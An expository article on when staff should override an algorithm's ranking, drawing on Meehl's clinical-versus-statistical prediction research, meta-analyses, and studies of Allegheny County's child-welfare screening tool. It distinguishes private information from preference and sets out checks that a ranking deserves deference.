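# Overriding an algorithm's ranking: how to tell information from preference

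## What an override is, and why the formula is the starting point

An override is a human decision that differs from the one an algorithm's ranking would have produced. Employers, hospitals, courts and tax offices use statistical models to rank people or files, for example by the chance that an applicant will stay in the job or that a patient will get worse. In most of these places, someone has the authority to move a name up or down. Sometimes that person knows something the model's data do not contain, and sometimes they simply like the applicant. The two cases can look identical on the list, which shows only that a name moved.

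Researchers have compared experts' forecasts with those of formulas since the 1920s. The formulas have done well enough that following a formula's ranking is the sensible default, and anyone who wants to override it should give a reason.

### The terms, and an example

Suppose a training programme has 1,000 applicants and 300 places. A model uses the application forms and the records of past trainees to compute each applicant's chance of completing the course, and the staff sort the applicants by that figure. The result is a *ranking*, a list of cases ordered by a score that a statistical model or fixed formula computes from recorded data. The *baseline* is the decision the staff would make by applying the ranking as it stands, which here means admitting the top 300. The *cutoff* is the score or place at which the baseline decision changes. Here it is place 300, where the applicant has a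 predicted chance of 60%.

A staff member wants to admit a woman far below that line, with a predicted chance of 40%. Admitting her is an *override*, and her case is an *exception*. Since there are only 300 places, the applicant at place 300 loses that place and becomes the *displaced case*. When the number of places is fixed, every exception has a displaced case, usually someone whom nobody on the staff has met and who never learns what happened.

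One possible justification for the move is *private information*, a fact about the outcome that the person has and the model's inputs do not contain, even indirectly. Suppose the staff member has learned in conversation that the applicant has just given up a night job that would have clashed with classes. If the form asks about working hours and she filled it in after leaving the job, the forecast already reflects this fact, and adjusting for it again makes the forecast worse. If she left the job after sending the form, the fact may well be private information.

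A *preference* is a reason that does not improve prediction of the stated outcome and does not serve an aim the institution has adopted. Favouring an applicant who went to the same school as you is a preference. If the programme has formally decided to keep some places for people from one district, overriding the ranking to fill those places is not a preference, even though the reason for it does not help predict who will complete the programme.

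All of this assumes that the model is *calibrated*, meaning that among cases given a 40% chance, about 40% have the outcome. Calibration describes groups, and people have long objected to applying group rates to individuals. Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, recounts the psychologist Gordon Allport's 1942 argument that a particular delinquent either will or will not reoffend, so an 80% rate among people like him is not *his* chance. The epidemiologist Bradford Hill had a good reply to this kind of argument, which was that if every patient is unique, the doctor's past patients are no guide either, and the doctor has nothing to go on.

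Allport's point still affects how we judge overrides. The woman with the 40% forecast will either finish or drop out, and neither result shows that the forecast was wrong, because two in five such applicants finish. We can only tell whether the staff member knew something the forecast left out by looking at a number of exceptions.

### Formulas against experts

In his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, the psychologist Paul Meehl framed the comparison between experts and formulas in the way that has lasted. He asked which forecasts better from the same information about a person, when the question has a few possible answers, such as whether a prisoner will break parole. An expert can weigh the information in his head, which Meehl called the clinical method whether or not the expert worked in a clinic. The alternative is to combine the information with a formula or table,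 using the same steps every time.

Meehl found between 16 and 20 studies, depending on how strictly one chose them. He reported that the formula did about as well or better in all but one, according to the passages reproduced in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, noted that that study's statistics were inflated and that Meehl should have scored it as a tie.

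One of the studies resembles the training programme. Theodore Sarbin compared two ways of predicting the first-term grades of 162 students who entered the University of Minnesota's arts college in 1939. In the first, a clerk put each student's high-school rank and aptitude-test score into an equation derived from an earlier group of students. In the second, five counsellors, four of them with doctorates, made their own forecasts. They had the same two numbers, an interviewer's notes, an inventory of vocational interests, a personality inventory, further test scores and an eight-page form completed by the student, and they also interviewed each student. For women, the two methods did about equally well, with correlations between forecast and grades of 0.69 for the counsellors and 0.70 for the equation. For men, the correlations were 0.35 for the counsellors and 0.45 for the equation. Meehl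 in 1954 saw no significant difference between the methods, while Grove and Meehl later called the gap for men significant. On either reading, the counsellors' forecasts were no more accurate than the equation's, even with the interviews and extra information.

A similar study, by Melton, came closer to testing overrides. Fourteen counsellors, all graduate students, predicted the grades of 543 first-year students after interviews of 45 minutes to an hour. Eleven were less accurate than a two-variable equation, and the other three beat it by margins that could be luck. Melton also looked at what happened when counsellors saw the equation's forecast before making their own. Their forecasts still tended to be less accurate than the equation's, so changing its answer did more harm than good. This is one old study, and the statistical support for that last result was borderline.

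Meehl was more careful about the studies he collected than his later reputation suggests. He pointed out that nearly all of them predicted one of three things (success in schooling or training, return to crime, or recovery from psychosis), that readers knew little about how skilled the experts were, and that some equations had an unfair advantage because researchers had tested them on the same people they had used to fit them. He called for more research, which later studies provided.

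The biggest collection is a meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of earlier studies, that William Grove and four colleagues published in 2000. Grove and Meehl had already summarised it in 1996. It covers 136 studies of health and human behaviour, with forecasters who ranged from medical specialists to parole boards and admissions committees. The researchers treated a difference as decisive only if it was about as large as the gap between being right 50% and 60% of the time. By that standard 64 studies favoured the formula, 64 were roughly ties and 8 favoured the expert. (The published shares, as Recht reports them, are nearly the same: 46%, 48% and just under 6%.)

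Grove's team accepted a study only if the expert and the formula had the same information, or if one had everything the other had and more. In most of the studies the expert had more, and in none did the formula. So in many of the 64 ties, the expert had extra information and still did no better than the formula. The team also left out comparisons in which experts could decline to judge the hard cases while the formula had to score everybody. Grove and Meehl had hoped that the 8 studies experts won would point to a field or profession in which judgment reliably beats the formula, but they found none. Experience and length of training made little or no difference.

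When an expert and a formula are equally accurate, the formula has the advantage of usually being cheaper than an interview.

Later work has mostly measured how large the formula's advantage is. *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (Ægisdóttir, White and colleagues, 2006) covered 67 studies of mental health practitioners from 56 years of research and found statistical methods somewhat more accurate. A Palo Alto University discussion of violence risk assessment tools reports the advantage as 13% greater accuracy overall and 17% for violent or criminal behaviour. By Recht's count, 52% of 48 predictions in the meta-analysis favoured the formula, 38% were comparable and 10% favoured the practitioner.

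The gap looks larger in hiring. *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) pooled 25 samples from 17 studies in which a formula and a human judge combined the same, or nearly the same, information about workers or students. Using the formula improved prediction of job performance by more than 50%, even though many of the judges knew the job and the organisation well.

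Comparing doctors with formulas requires more caution in medical diagnosis. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (2015) attributes the differences between them largely to the threshold each uses for calling a patient ill. A doctor with a lower threshold misses fewer sick patients but diagnoses more healthy people as ill. Which is better then depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does, which a count of correct answers doesn't measure.

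### Why extra facts so often fail to help

People seem to be good at gathering information and poor at combining it. Grove and Meehl describe an early study of electroshock treatment for schizophrenia that illustrates this. A formula added up 30 ratings on a fixed scale, drawn from patients' histories and psychiatric examinations. Much of this input was human judgment, some of it as impressionistic as whether the patient had an "anal-erotic" character. Yet the formula correctly identified 90% of the patients who went into remission and 85% of those who did not improve, compared with 52% and 49% for the psychiatric staff.

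Much of the trouble with human judgment is inconsistency. An admissions officer may weigh school grades heavily for one candidate and lightly for the next, because something in the second interview made grades seem unimportant. Kuncel and colleagues review research in which investigators estimated the average weights a judge had used and then applied those weights mechanically to every case. The resulting formula predicted better than the judge did. If the judge's departures from those average weights had reflected real insight, the formula should have done worse.

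Studies in the same line of research measure such insight by correlating the part of a judge's forecasts that a weighted sum of the recorded facts cannot reproduce with the part of the outcomes that such a sum cannot predict. A positive correlation means that the judge saw something real that the weighted sum does not capture. According to Kuncel and colleagues, the correlation is typically zero or very small.

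That is fairly strong evidence against letting people depart from a ranking whenever they feel like it, but weaker evidence against any particular departure. Most of these studies compared an expert's forecasts with a formula's across every case, whereas someone who overrides a ranking accepts most of it and changes a few positions. A fact that matters enormously in one case out of a hundred would barely change a correlation calculated across all hundred.

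### The broken leg

Meehl supplied the standard example of such a fact. A table of past behaviour shows that Professor Glotz goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays, so the forecast for this Friday is 90%. Then we learn that he has just broken his leg. A sensible person would lower the forecast to nearly zero, but the table still gives 90% because it has no column for broken legs.

The table was accurate about ordinary Fridays and will be again when the leg heals, but its inputs leave out the injury, which almost settles the question. A good record on other Fridays can't make up for that missing fact. Some overrides must therefore be right, because in almost any setting a decisive event can happen that nobody thought to record.

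The story doesn't show how often broken legs occur, or how often a person who believes he has spotted one is right. Meehl's answer was to count how often clinicians are right when they insist that a case is different. Recht objects to judging forecasts only by their averages, but he agrees that by that measure seventy years of studies have supported Meehl.

### An override can carry information and still be a mistake

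Keeping count of the exceptions requires deciding what to count, and people tend to confuse two questions: whether the exceptions did better than the model predicted, and whether they did better than the cases they displaced would have done.

An *informative override* is one whose cases turn out better, in the direction claimed, than the model predicted. A *worthwhile override* is one whose result is better than the displaced case would have given. Suppose the training programme's staff make 20 exceptions for applicants to whom the model gives a 40% chance of finishing. The model's forecast implies that 8 of them will finish, but 11 do, a rate of 55%. Ignoring chance, the overrides were informative. But the 20 people who lost their places had a predicted chance of about 60%. If that figure was right, 12 of them would have finished, so the overrides were not worthwhile, because they left the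 programme with one fewer graduate.

The table sets that case beside two others, each with 20 exceptions and the same displaced applicants.

| Predicted chance of the exceptions | Completions the model predicts | Actual completions | Completions expected from the displaced | Informative? | Worthwhile? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 8 | 11 | 12 | Yes | No |
| 40% | 8 | 14 | 12 | Yes | Yes |
| 55% | 11 | 11 | 12 | No | No |

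Let *p* be the predicted completion rate of the exceptions, *g* the amount by which their actual rate exceeds it, and *c* the rate the displaced applicants would have had. The overrides are informative if *g* is above zero and worthwhile only if *p* + *g* is above *c*. For an applicant at 59%, a gain of a little over one percentage point is enough. An applicant at 40% needs a gain of more than twenty points, so staff need more information to justify exceptions further down the list.

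The mistake in the table's first row is easy to make in good faith. The staff member sees eleven graduates where the model predicted eight and feels vindicated, but nobody sees the twelve people who would have graduated if the programme hadn't turned them away.

The two answers also call for different responses. If the people staff admit as exceptions do better than forecast, the staff know something that the model should perhaps take into account, even if their overrides have so far reduced the number of graduates. Overrides can also be worthwhile when staff have no extra information. Suppose the model overestimates applicants near the cutoff, so that only half of those with a predicted 60% chance of finishing do so. If staff replace twenty of them with people who have a predicted 55% chance, and that prediction is accurate, 11 will graduate instead of 10. The programme gains only because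 the model was wrong about the applicants near the cutoff, since the staff knew nothing special about the people they admitted.

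## Checking that the ranking deserves deference

A bad forecast is easy to beat. If a model leaves out school grades, a staff member who glances at them will improve on it, and her successful overrides will look like insight even though they only reveal the model's faults. So somebody has to establish that the ranking is worth following before anyone weighs a reason for an exception or credits a colleague with good judgment.

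An override also fixes only the case someone noticed. A fault in the model affects every similar case on the list, including those of people who have nobody to speak for them, and correcting the model helps them all. When a decision can't wait for a corrected model, staff can often correct the wrong input and recompute the score without relying on anyone's hunch about the outcome.

The checks below start with the model's purpose and end with its fine detail, because measuring a model's precision is of little use if it forecasts the wrong thing.

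### The right outcome

Much of the evidence comes from one tool, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, child welfare hotline workers decide whether to "screen in" a report of possible neglect, which means sending it for investigation. Since August 2016, the tool has given them a score based on county records such as earlier reports, time in jail, juvenile probation and use of public mental health services. State law requires the county to investigate the most serious allegations whatever the score, so the tool matters only for the rest.

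The first version contained two models. One estimated the chance of another report within two years if the county did not investigate, and the other estimated the chance of the child entering foster care within two years if it did. The county dropped the first model in 2018. In an April 2024 review of research, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services explained that a high score for repeat reports could reflect things other than serious abuse or neglect. Hotline staff had noticed the same problem. For *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) observed and interviewed 13 of them. One was seen reviewing the file of a divorced couple who had reported each other three times without any report being substantiated. A model built to predict repeat reports would correctly rank that family high.

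Foster care placement is a better outcome to predict, but people still dispute it. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a US civil rights organisation, audited the tool using county data. The ACLU's *The Devil is in the Details* objects that the tool predicts the agency's own actions and also influences them. A high score makes an investigation more likely, and an investigation can lead to the child's removal, which then counts as a correct forecast.

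The county's 2024 review does not mention the audit, but it contains a partial answer. The department describes the outcome as safety problems so serious that a judge orders the child's removal, and it points out that investigators and caseworkers never see the score. The score therefore can't sway them directly, but it can still affect which families are investigated, and as a hotline worker told Cheng and colleagues, only the agency can remove a child.

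The best evidence for the tool on this point comes from hospital stays for injuries, an outcome the agency does not control. Cheng and colleagues cite earlier research in which children with higher scores on the second version also had more of these stays, so the score seems to track harm to children. But hotline workers mostly ask about something more immediate, such as whether there is food in the fridge or whether a parent is on drugs. When a worker overrides a low score and screens in a child for a reason like that, she may be pursuing an aim that the agency has adopted and the model leaves out. In that case, her override doesn't test the forecast.

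The institution can ask whether it would be content to act on the forecast if the forecast were perfect. If a training programme exists to get people into work, for example, even a perfect forecast of who completes the course would leave out whether they find jobs.

### Better than the alternatives, on recent local cases

Next, the model has to outperform the institution's alternatives, which should include both current practice and something crude, such as sorting applicants by school grades. If a model with hundreds of inputs does no better than one column of the application form, staff who override it by looking at that column have not discovered anything.

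Cheng and colleagues compared the hotline workers' decisions with a hypothetical policy of screening in every child with an Allegheny tool score of 15 or more and nobody else. They counted a decision to investigate as correct if the child entered foster care within two years or was the subject of another report within two months, and a decision not to investigate as correct if neither happened. In the year and a half before the hotline began using the tool, the policy would have been right 55.2% of the time, and the workers were right 49.7%. Afterward, the policy would have been right 51.0% of the time, and the workers, who could now see the score, were right 46.5%.

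The tool does modestly better than the workers on this measure. However, the workers' decisions influenced the outcomes used to judge both the tool and the workers, because a child is less likely to enter foster care if nobody investigates. The measure also uses the outcomes the tool was trained to predict, while the workers had other aims.

The county makes a broader case, reporting that before the tool, workers sent nearly half of the lowest-risk reports for investigation and turned away a quarter of the highest-risk ones. Those risk levels come from the model, so the figures show that workers disagreed with it, but only evidence about what happened to the children can show who was right. The county also cites a California comparison between a similar model and a risk checklist that caseworkers fill in by hand. Of the children the model placed in its top 7%, 74.9% entered foster care, compared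 with 50.3% in a group of the same size that the checklist rated highest. That is a large gap in an actual outcome, but it comes from another state and a different model.

A tool can predict better in the place it was built for. In *The Home-Field Advantage and the Perils of Professional Judgment*, Grant Duwe and Michael Rocque (2018) compared Static-99R, a scale used in many places, with the MnSOST-3, which Minnesota had built for its own prisoners. They tested both on 650 sex offenders released from Minnesota prisons in 2012. The MnSOST-3 predicted rearrest and reconviction for sex offences better on most of the measures. Duwe had helped to develop it, and one year's releases from one state can't settle how large the home advantage usually is. Still, an institution that buys a tool should test it on its own cases before relying on accuracy figures from elsewhere.

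The cases should also be recent. According to the ACLU, a child who scored 20 on the Allegheny tool in 2021 had an estimated chance of removal in the top 5% of a comparison group drawn from reports made between 2010 and 2014.

The ACLU also tested simpler versions of the model and measured each one's AUC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen child who was later removed above a randomly chosen child who was not. Random ranking would score 0.5. The full model scored 0.739, and a version retrained without juvenile probation records scored 0.737. Dropping the mental health data, or the fields that record whether someone had *ever* been in jail or eligible for benefits, also lowered the AUC by less than 0.01.

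Several models do about equally well but treat families differently. Without the probation records, over 10% fewer of the families with such a record would have been labeled "high risk". This doesn't show that the full model is bad, but the institution can't choose between the versions on accuracy alone, so it has to choose openly. If it doesn't, workers will make the choice themselves through their overrides.

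### Calibration, overall and by group

A model can rank people in roughly the right order and still estimate their probabilities wrongly. This matters for overrides because a staff member needs to know what the forecast is before she can claim to know better.

The Allegheny score is easy to misread. Each step from 1 to 20 stands for 5% of the children in the test data, ordered by estimated risk. Fewer than half of the children who score 20 enter foster care. A worker who takes a 20 to mean near-certainty might see that most of these children stay at home and wrongly conclude that the tool exaggerates the risk. To check calibration, someone has to convert each score into the percentage of children expected to enter foster care, then compare it with the percentage who did.

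Checks of a ranking also have to use the unit that the decision concerns. The tool's developers mostly tested it child by child, but hotline workers see one result for the whole household, based on the highest-scoring child. If each of three siblings had an independent 5% chance of scoring 20, about 14% of such households would show a 20. Siblings' scores are related, so the true figure will differ. The ACLU found that the household labels marked 33% of Black households as high risk, against 20% of other households, and that the number of children did not explain the difference. When its researchers measured performance by household, they sometimes found a lower AUC, more false alarms and larger racial differences than in the child-by-child results.

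Good calibration overall can hide errors that cancel out between groups. Suppose the training programme's model gives 200 applicants a 60% chance of finishing, and 120 of them finish. Of the 100 who live near the college, 70 finish, and of the 100 who live an hour away, 50 do. A staff member who keeps replacing distant applicants with local ones will beat the forecast every year. If home address is already one of the model's inputs, she has no private information. The model is poorly fitted to address, and refitting it would apply what she noticed to every applicant.

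The check needs enough cases. If 25 people each have a 60% chance of finishing, anywhere from 10 to 20 might finish by luck alone, so a small programme may need to pool several years of results before it can learn much about any one group.

### Correct inputs at the moment of decision

A model can pass every test on historical data and still give wrong scores in use if the live system feeds it the wrong values. This happened in Allegheny County for much of the tool's first year and a half.

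When a worker requested a score, the software queried the county's databases. The queries wrongly returned zero for some fields, so a family with a long history could look like a family with none. A less serious mismatch arose because the adults' roles in a case sometimes changed later, for example when investigators identified a different person as the alleged perpetrator, so a score recalculated afterwards used different facts.

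Each report now had two scores, the one workers saw and the one the model gave with the correct data. Most pairs were equal or close. Where they differed, researchers could see whether workers had followed a wrong number. The errors also affected which reports the system flagged as mandatory screen-ins. It flagged a report if any child's foster care score was 18 or more, and a worker then needed a supervisor's approval to leave the report uninvestigated. Cheng and colleagues found that supervisors screened out 21% of the children with the flag.

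De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, examined what workers did when two reports showed similar scores but one of the scores was too low. Among reports showing 11 to 15, workers screened in almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher and around 30% of the others. Investigators then accepted more than half of the under-scored families for services, compared with 15% of the rest. So the workers had picked out families who needed help even though the displayed scores understated their risk.

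The workers did take the tool into account. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, a longer 2022 paper by Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova with the same main title, compares 12,680 reports from before the tool's arrival with 10,946 from after it. Workers screened in 65% of the reports that deserved the mandatory flag before the tool arrived and 77% afterward. For the other reports, the share fell from 61% to 49%. The two papers use different selections of reports, so their percentages don't match.

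The longer paper also made a stricter comparison between reports with the same *correct* score, adjusting for the month, the worker and the type of allegation. The odds that workers would investigate were about 70% higher when the score on the screen was too low than when it was correct, even though a low score should, if anything, have discouraged them. The under-scored families who were investigated also had nearly three times the odds of receiving services or having an old case reopened, so they were in more trouble than even the corrected score suggested.

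When the displayed score was too high, the results were less clear. Workers were slightly more likely to investigate, and the families they investigated were no less likely to need services. More worryingly, workers seemed more likely to investigate the 41 reports flagged by mistake than similar reports without the flag, and these investigations were less likely to lead to services. With so few cases, this is only a hint, and it fell short of the researchers' standard of proof. But it makes sense that a worker would go along with a wrong recommendation more often when disagreeing means asking a supervisor.

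In the first paper, workers screened in 57% of wrongly flagged reports and 66% of flagged reports overall. This seems to conflict with the other finding, but both can be true, because workers may resist a mistaken flag more than a deserved one and still investigate more often than they would have with no flag.

An important weakness of the study is that the errors were not random. A false zero changes a score only if the true value was something else, so families with records were more likely to be affected. The researchers could predict the size of the error moderately well from other facts about the case, so workers may have been responding to real differences between families without noticing that a score was wrong. The researchers also couldn't reproduce the glitch, and they knew the results of investigations only for families that workers had chosen to investigate. They can still say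 with some confidence that workers did not follow the displayed score blindly.

It is less clear how far this supports overrides in general. Throughout the glitch, workers could see the correct history in the county's records. To the extent that they relied on it, they had no private information in this report's sense, because a working model would have used the same facts. Their overrides made up for a broken database query, which was valuable for the children concerned, but the lasting remedy was to fix the query.

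It also depended on skills that may not last. Many of the workers had learned to read the records before the tool existed, and Fogliato and colleagues don't know whether people hired later would do as well. Recht lists the erosion of expertise among the dangers of relying on such systems.

To catch this kind of fault without depending on alert staff, an institution should save the input values behind every score, compare a sample with values recomputed from the source records, and look for fields in which zeros or blanks have suddenly become common. When De-Arteaga and colleagues made this comparison after the fact, the false zeros were obvious.

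### When records cover some families better than others

Accurate inputs can still mislead if they cover some families more fully than others. Hotline staff told Cheng and colleagues that the Allegheny tool scored families too high if they used public services and too low if they didn't. The county has a record of a parent's therapy when it is provided through a public programme, but not when it is covered by private insurance.

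This matters for racial disparities because Black families in the county appear in these records more often. If the county had screened in every child with a score of 15 or more, it would have investigated 71% of the Black children reported and 51% of the white children, a gap of 20 percentage points. The workers, who saw the scores and could override them, investigated 61.8% and 52.8%, a gap of 9 points. Before the county introduced the tool, the gap was 11.3 points.

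The workers overrode the score in both directions. They screened out many children of both races whom the score had flagged for investigation, and screened in many whom it had not. But they screened out a larger share of the Black children than of the white children, which narrowed the racial gap. Some told the researchers they consciously allowed for biased reporting. Others said they never considered race and that the smaller gap was a by-product of looking at the whole case.

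The county credits the tool with reducing racial disparities. Both claims can be true, because the county compares decisions made with the tool to earlier decisions, while Cheng and colleagues compare them to what the tool would have done alone. Cheng and colleagues doubt that anyone can say how much of the fall from 11.3 to 9 points the tool caused, because the county introduced it everywhere at once while other policies were also changing.

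A smaller gap could mean that workers corrected an error in the scores or that they failed to investigate some Black children who were in danger, so it does not prove that the overrides were right. The accuracy figures don't resolve this, because they rely on foster care and repeat reports, which may carry the same bias. The interviews took place in 2021, but the decisions date from 2016 to 2018, so the staff's explanations may not apply to the earlier period. If the workers are right about public records, though, the tool's scores are wrong in a predictable way for thousands of families. The county could then adjust the model or stop using those records, instead of relying on each worker to make a private correction of unknown size.

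### Near-ties

Even a sound model can't distinguish between everyone on its list. If the person ranked 300th has a forecast of 60% and the person ranked 301st has 59.8%, choosing the lower-ranked person is technically an override, but the ranking gave hardly any reason to prefer either.

*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that shows how large this uncertainty can be. The researchers worked with a selective American university during its 2022 admissions round and built two models to predict whether it would admit an applicant. Both models used the same method and the same kinds of information, but the first was trained on one earlier year of applications and the second on two. The models performed almost equally well on past applicants, with AUCs of 0.869 and 0.878 in one test.

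Each model then sorted the 19,545 new applicants into ten bands. The two models put 73.2% of them in different bands. The average difference was one and a half bands, and disagreement was most common in the middle of the list. An applicant's place depended to a surprising degree on whether an extra year of data was included.

The researchers used this disagreement to test whether the score admissions officers saw affected applicants' chances of admission. For each applicant, a computer randomly selected which model's score to show. The officers didn't know which model it came from, and the university did not use the score as a cutoff. Among the 14,305 applicants on whom the models disagreed, showing the higher score raised the chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points, which could easily be luck (p = 0.21). Larger disagreements between the models did not have a consistently larger effect.

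The officers, then, were not strongly swayed by arbitrary differences between two models. But the margin of error runs from roughly 0.2 points below zero to 1.1 points above it. Only about 4% of these applicants got in, so an effect at the top of that range would matter to them. We also can't tell from the experiment whether the officers chose well, because the models predicted the university's own decisions and there was no later outcome, such as graduation, by which to judge the officers or the models.

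For overrides, the disagreement between the models is at least as useful as the main result. Any institution can check for such disagreement by rebuilding its model several times, with different years or random samples of past cases, and seeing who moves across the cutoff between versions. People who keep crossing it are effectively tied. A manager should not demand strong evidence before letting staff choose among them, or credit staff with insight when the choice turns out well.

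Agreement between versions is less reassuring than it looks, because versions that all lack the same important fact can agree and still be wrong.

### Whether the scoring favours formulas

All these checks judge a model by its average results. Recht argues that once everyone agrees on a fixed set of recorded facts, a short list of possible outcomes and an average score as the measure of success, formulas beat human intuition "almost by definition". He calls this "metrical determinism", meaning that the rules of evaluation determine which procedure is best.

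Suppose, for example, that 100 applicants have identical forms and 70 of them will finish the course. A forecaster predicts whether each applicant will finish and earns a point for each correct prediction. If she predicts that all of them will finish, she earns 70 points. If she instead predicts that 70 will finish and 30 won't, with no information to tell them apart, she can expect 49 correct predictions in the first group and 9 in the second, for a total of 58 points.

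More generally, if a share *r* will finish and she says yes to a share *q*, her expected accuracy is *qr* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *r*). This is a weighted average of *r* and 1 − *r*, so it can't exceed the larger of the two. She does best by looking up the rate for people with that form and giving the likelier answer every time. The same holds for every other set of identical forms, so her best overall policy is a formula that applies these rates consistently.

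The mathematics is correct and helps explain why inconsistent judges do badly, but it applies only when the person and the formula know the same things. Suppose a staff member has found out that 10 of the 100 applicants have already taken jobs elsewhere and won't finish. She says no to those 10 and yes to the rest, and scores 80. Even with average scoring, she beats the formula, gaining one point for each of the 10 applicants she identified.

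In many of the studies in the earlier meta-analyses, experts had extra information and usually still failed to beat the formula. This is an empirical finding about how people use what they know, and it isn't true by definition. The argument also doesn't guarantee that a particular model will outperform experts. Recht assumes that the future resembles the past, and a model built from old records, or from another state's prisoners, may have learned the wrong rates.

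His objection is stronger when it concerns what the score leaves out. If we only count correct answers, a needless visit to a family counts the same as leaving a child in danger. If the institution thinks the second mistake is ten times worse, the sensible policy is to investigate whenever the chance of danger is above one in eleven, or about 9%. A formula can apply this new cutoff too. So a complaint about the scoring often justifies changing the score and the cutoff for everyone, but it does little to justify letting each worker depart from the list as she sees fit.

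Some aims are hard to capture by predicting an outcome for each case. A university that wants a varied class can't choose one by scoring each applicant separately, and a hotline worker may owe a frightened child something that isn't measured by any outcome two years later. In such cases, the model's accuracy is a reason to defer to its predictions, but someone still has to decide how much the predicted outcome should count.

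## Weighing the reason for a single exception

A staff member who wants to depart from a ranking that has passed those checks has to say why. She might argue for admitting a woman by saying "I have a good feeling about her" or "she has just left her night job." Nobody will know for months whether the woman finishes the course, so the manager has to judge the reason itself. How strongly the staff member feels about it doesn't help. The manager can ask what kind of reason it is and, if it concerns the woman's chances of finishing, whether it raises them above those of the applicant she would displace.

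### Four kinds of reason

| Kind of reason | Example | Test question | What to do if the answer is yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fact the model lacks | She left a night job after sending in the form | Among applicants with her score, do those with this fact finish more often? | Estimate how much it raises her chance |
| An error in the model's inputs | Her file contains another person's failed course | Would correcting the entry change her score? | Correct it and recompute |
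| An aim the institution holds but the model does not measure | The programme keeps places for one district | Has the institution adopted this aim, and will staff apply it to everyone it fits? | Apply it to all of them |
| A preference | She went to the staff member's old school | Would the staff member still want to admit her if the reason had no bearing on completion or any adopted aim? | Follow the ranking |

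Correcting an input needs no override, but people may look for mistakes mainly in the files of applicants they like. If staff find a wrong entry in one file, they should check the same field for everyone near the cutoff. (A faulty query like the one at the Allegheny hotline affects many files at once.)

The same words can express several kinds of reason. Suppose a staff member says an applicant should get a place because she is a single mother. He may think single mothers finish more often than the model predicts, he may have in mind the programme's stated purpose of getting parents into work, or he may just feel sorry for her. Asking him which he means helps, because he can then be held to his answer. If he is making a prediction, he has to drop it when past records show that single mothers finish no more often than their scores suggest. He can't then keep the exception by saying it was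 about fairness all along, unless the programme has adopted fairness as an aim.

A preference in this sense can be decent. One of the most common is sympathy for an applicant the decision-maker has met, but the applicant who loses the place might have drawn just as much sympathy if anyone had met her.

### An aim must cover everyone it fits

Suppose a staff member wants to admit a man because he looks after a sick parent. If caring for a parent deserves weight, it should count for every applicant who does it, including those who never mentioned it and perhaps the applicant ranked 300th. If staff count it only for the man who brought it up, he gets the place because he told them about it.

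This is why the institution has to declare the aim. Applicants can then say that it applies to them, and other people can object to it. Declaring it also shows how many fewer students would graduate as a result. Suppose 40 carers fall below the cutoff with an average 45% chance of graduating, and the 40 people they would displace average 62%. Admitting all the carers would mean about seven fewer graduates. The programme may well decide that the aim justifies this, but a staff member who admits one carer at a time never has to make that decision.

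Robyn Dawes, a psychologist at the University of Oregon, ran into the same problem with applicants' special strengths. *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1993) describes his department's plan to screen out graduate applicants with low grades and test scores. In an earlier set of applications, the screen would have removed 55% of the people the admissions committee rejected and none of those it accepted. Dawes tested the screen for another year before using it. He told his colleagues that they would see only applicants who had passed, then secretly added any who had failed but seemed to have some strength that grades and scores did not show. His colleagues didn't notice, and they rated none of the added applicants highly enough to have a chance of admission. Whatever particular strength a failed applicant had, someone who passed the screen had a comparable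 one.

This was one department in one year, and the test was the committee's opinion rather than the students' later performance. But with any ranked list, a strength can seem to justify an exception until somebody checks whether the people who would lose their places have it too.

An institution that lets staff make exceptions can't always tell whether they share its aims. Xu (2024), in *Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions*, models the choice between acting on a prediction and handing the decision to someone who knows more but may have different aims. When weighing a single exception, it may therefore help to ask whether the people who set the programme's aims would make the same decision if they knew everything the staff member knows.

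### Meehl's answer

In 1957 Paul Meehl published "When Shall We Use Our Heads Instead of the Formula?" His own broken-leg example had given clinicians an argument that if a broken leg justifies ignoring the formula, so does their sense of what a patient is really like.

Meehl replied that a broken leg has features that most clinical impressions lack. An X-ray can establish it with near certainty. It is also very strongly tied to the outcome, and explaining why it keeps a man at home doesn't require a disputed theory of personality. And it is rare enough to be missing from the data, so the forecast could not have taken it into account.

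A counsellor's impression that an applicant "lacks commitment" is a weaker reason for an exception than a broken leg. Another counsellor might disagree, and even if both agree, many people who seem uncommitted finish their courses. Lack of commitment is also not a rare circumstance, since every applicant is committed to some degree, and the applicant's commitment has probably already affected her grades and attendance, which the model uses. Meehl concluded that we should overrule a formula when the case is as clear as a broken leg, and otherwise very rarely.

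Parole interviews in Pennsylvania show how weak such impressions can be. Dawes and colleagues describe a study of prisoners interviewed in 1977 and 1978. Interviewers rated each prisoner's prognosis and risk of future crime, and the parole board followed their final recommendation in all but one of 743 cases. Around a quarter of the people released failed on parole within a year. No rating had a correlation above 0.06 with any outcome. A formula using the type of offence, the number of convictions and recent breaches of prison rules had a correlation of 0.22, which is still weak but better than the interviewers achieved with the same facts. The study could not follow prisoners who stayed inside, so the interviewers may have been better at spotting the worst risks than these figures suggest. However, the board released almost 85% of the prisoners, so few were left out.

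In a 1989 article in *Science*, Dawes, Faust and Meehl warned that people see too many broken legs. When clinicians are free to modify a formula's conclusions, they make more wrong changes than right ones. Dawes and colleagues later described an experiment about baseball that shows how this can happen. Researchers asked people which players had won a most-valuable-player award in past seasons, and told them, correctly, that the player whose team finished higher had won 70% of the time. Participants who knew a lot about baseball did worse than those who knew little, apparently because they used the rule less often. Both groups on average did worse than the rule alone. Some of the experts may even have remembered who won, which is as good as a broken leg, but they must have lost more by trusting hunches elsewhere. (The three psychologists admit that researchers have tried this kind of test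 in only a few settings.)

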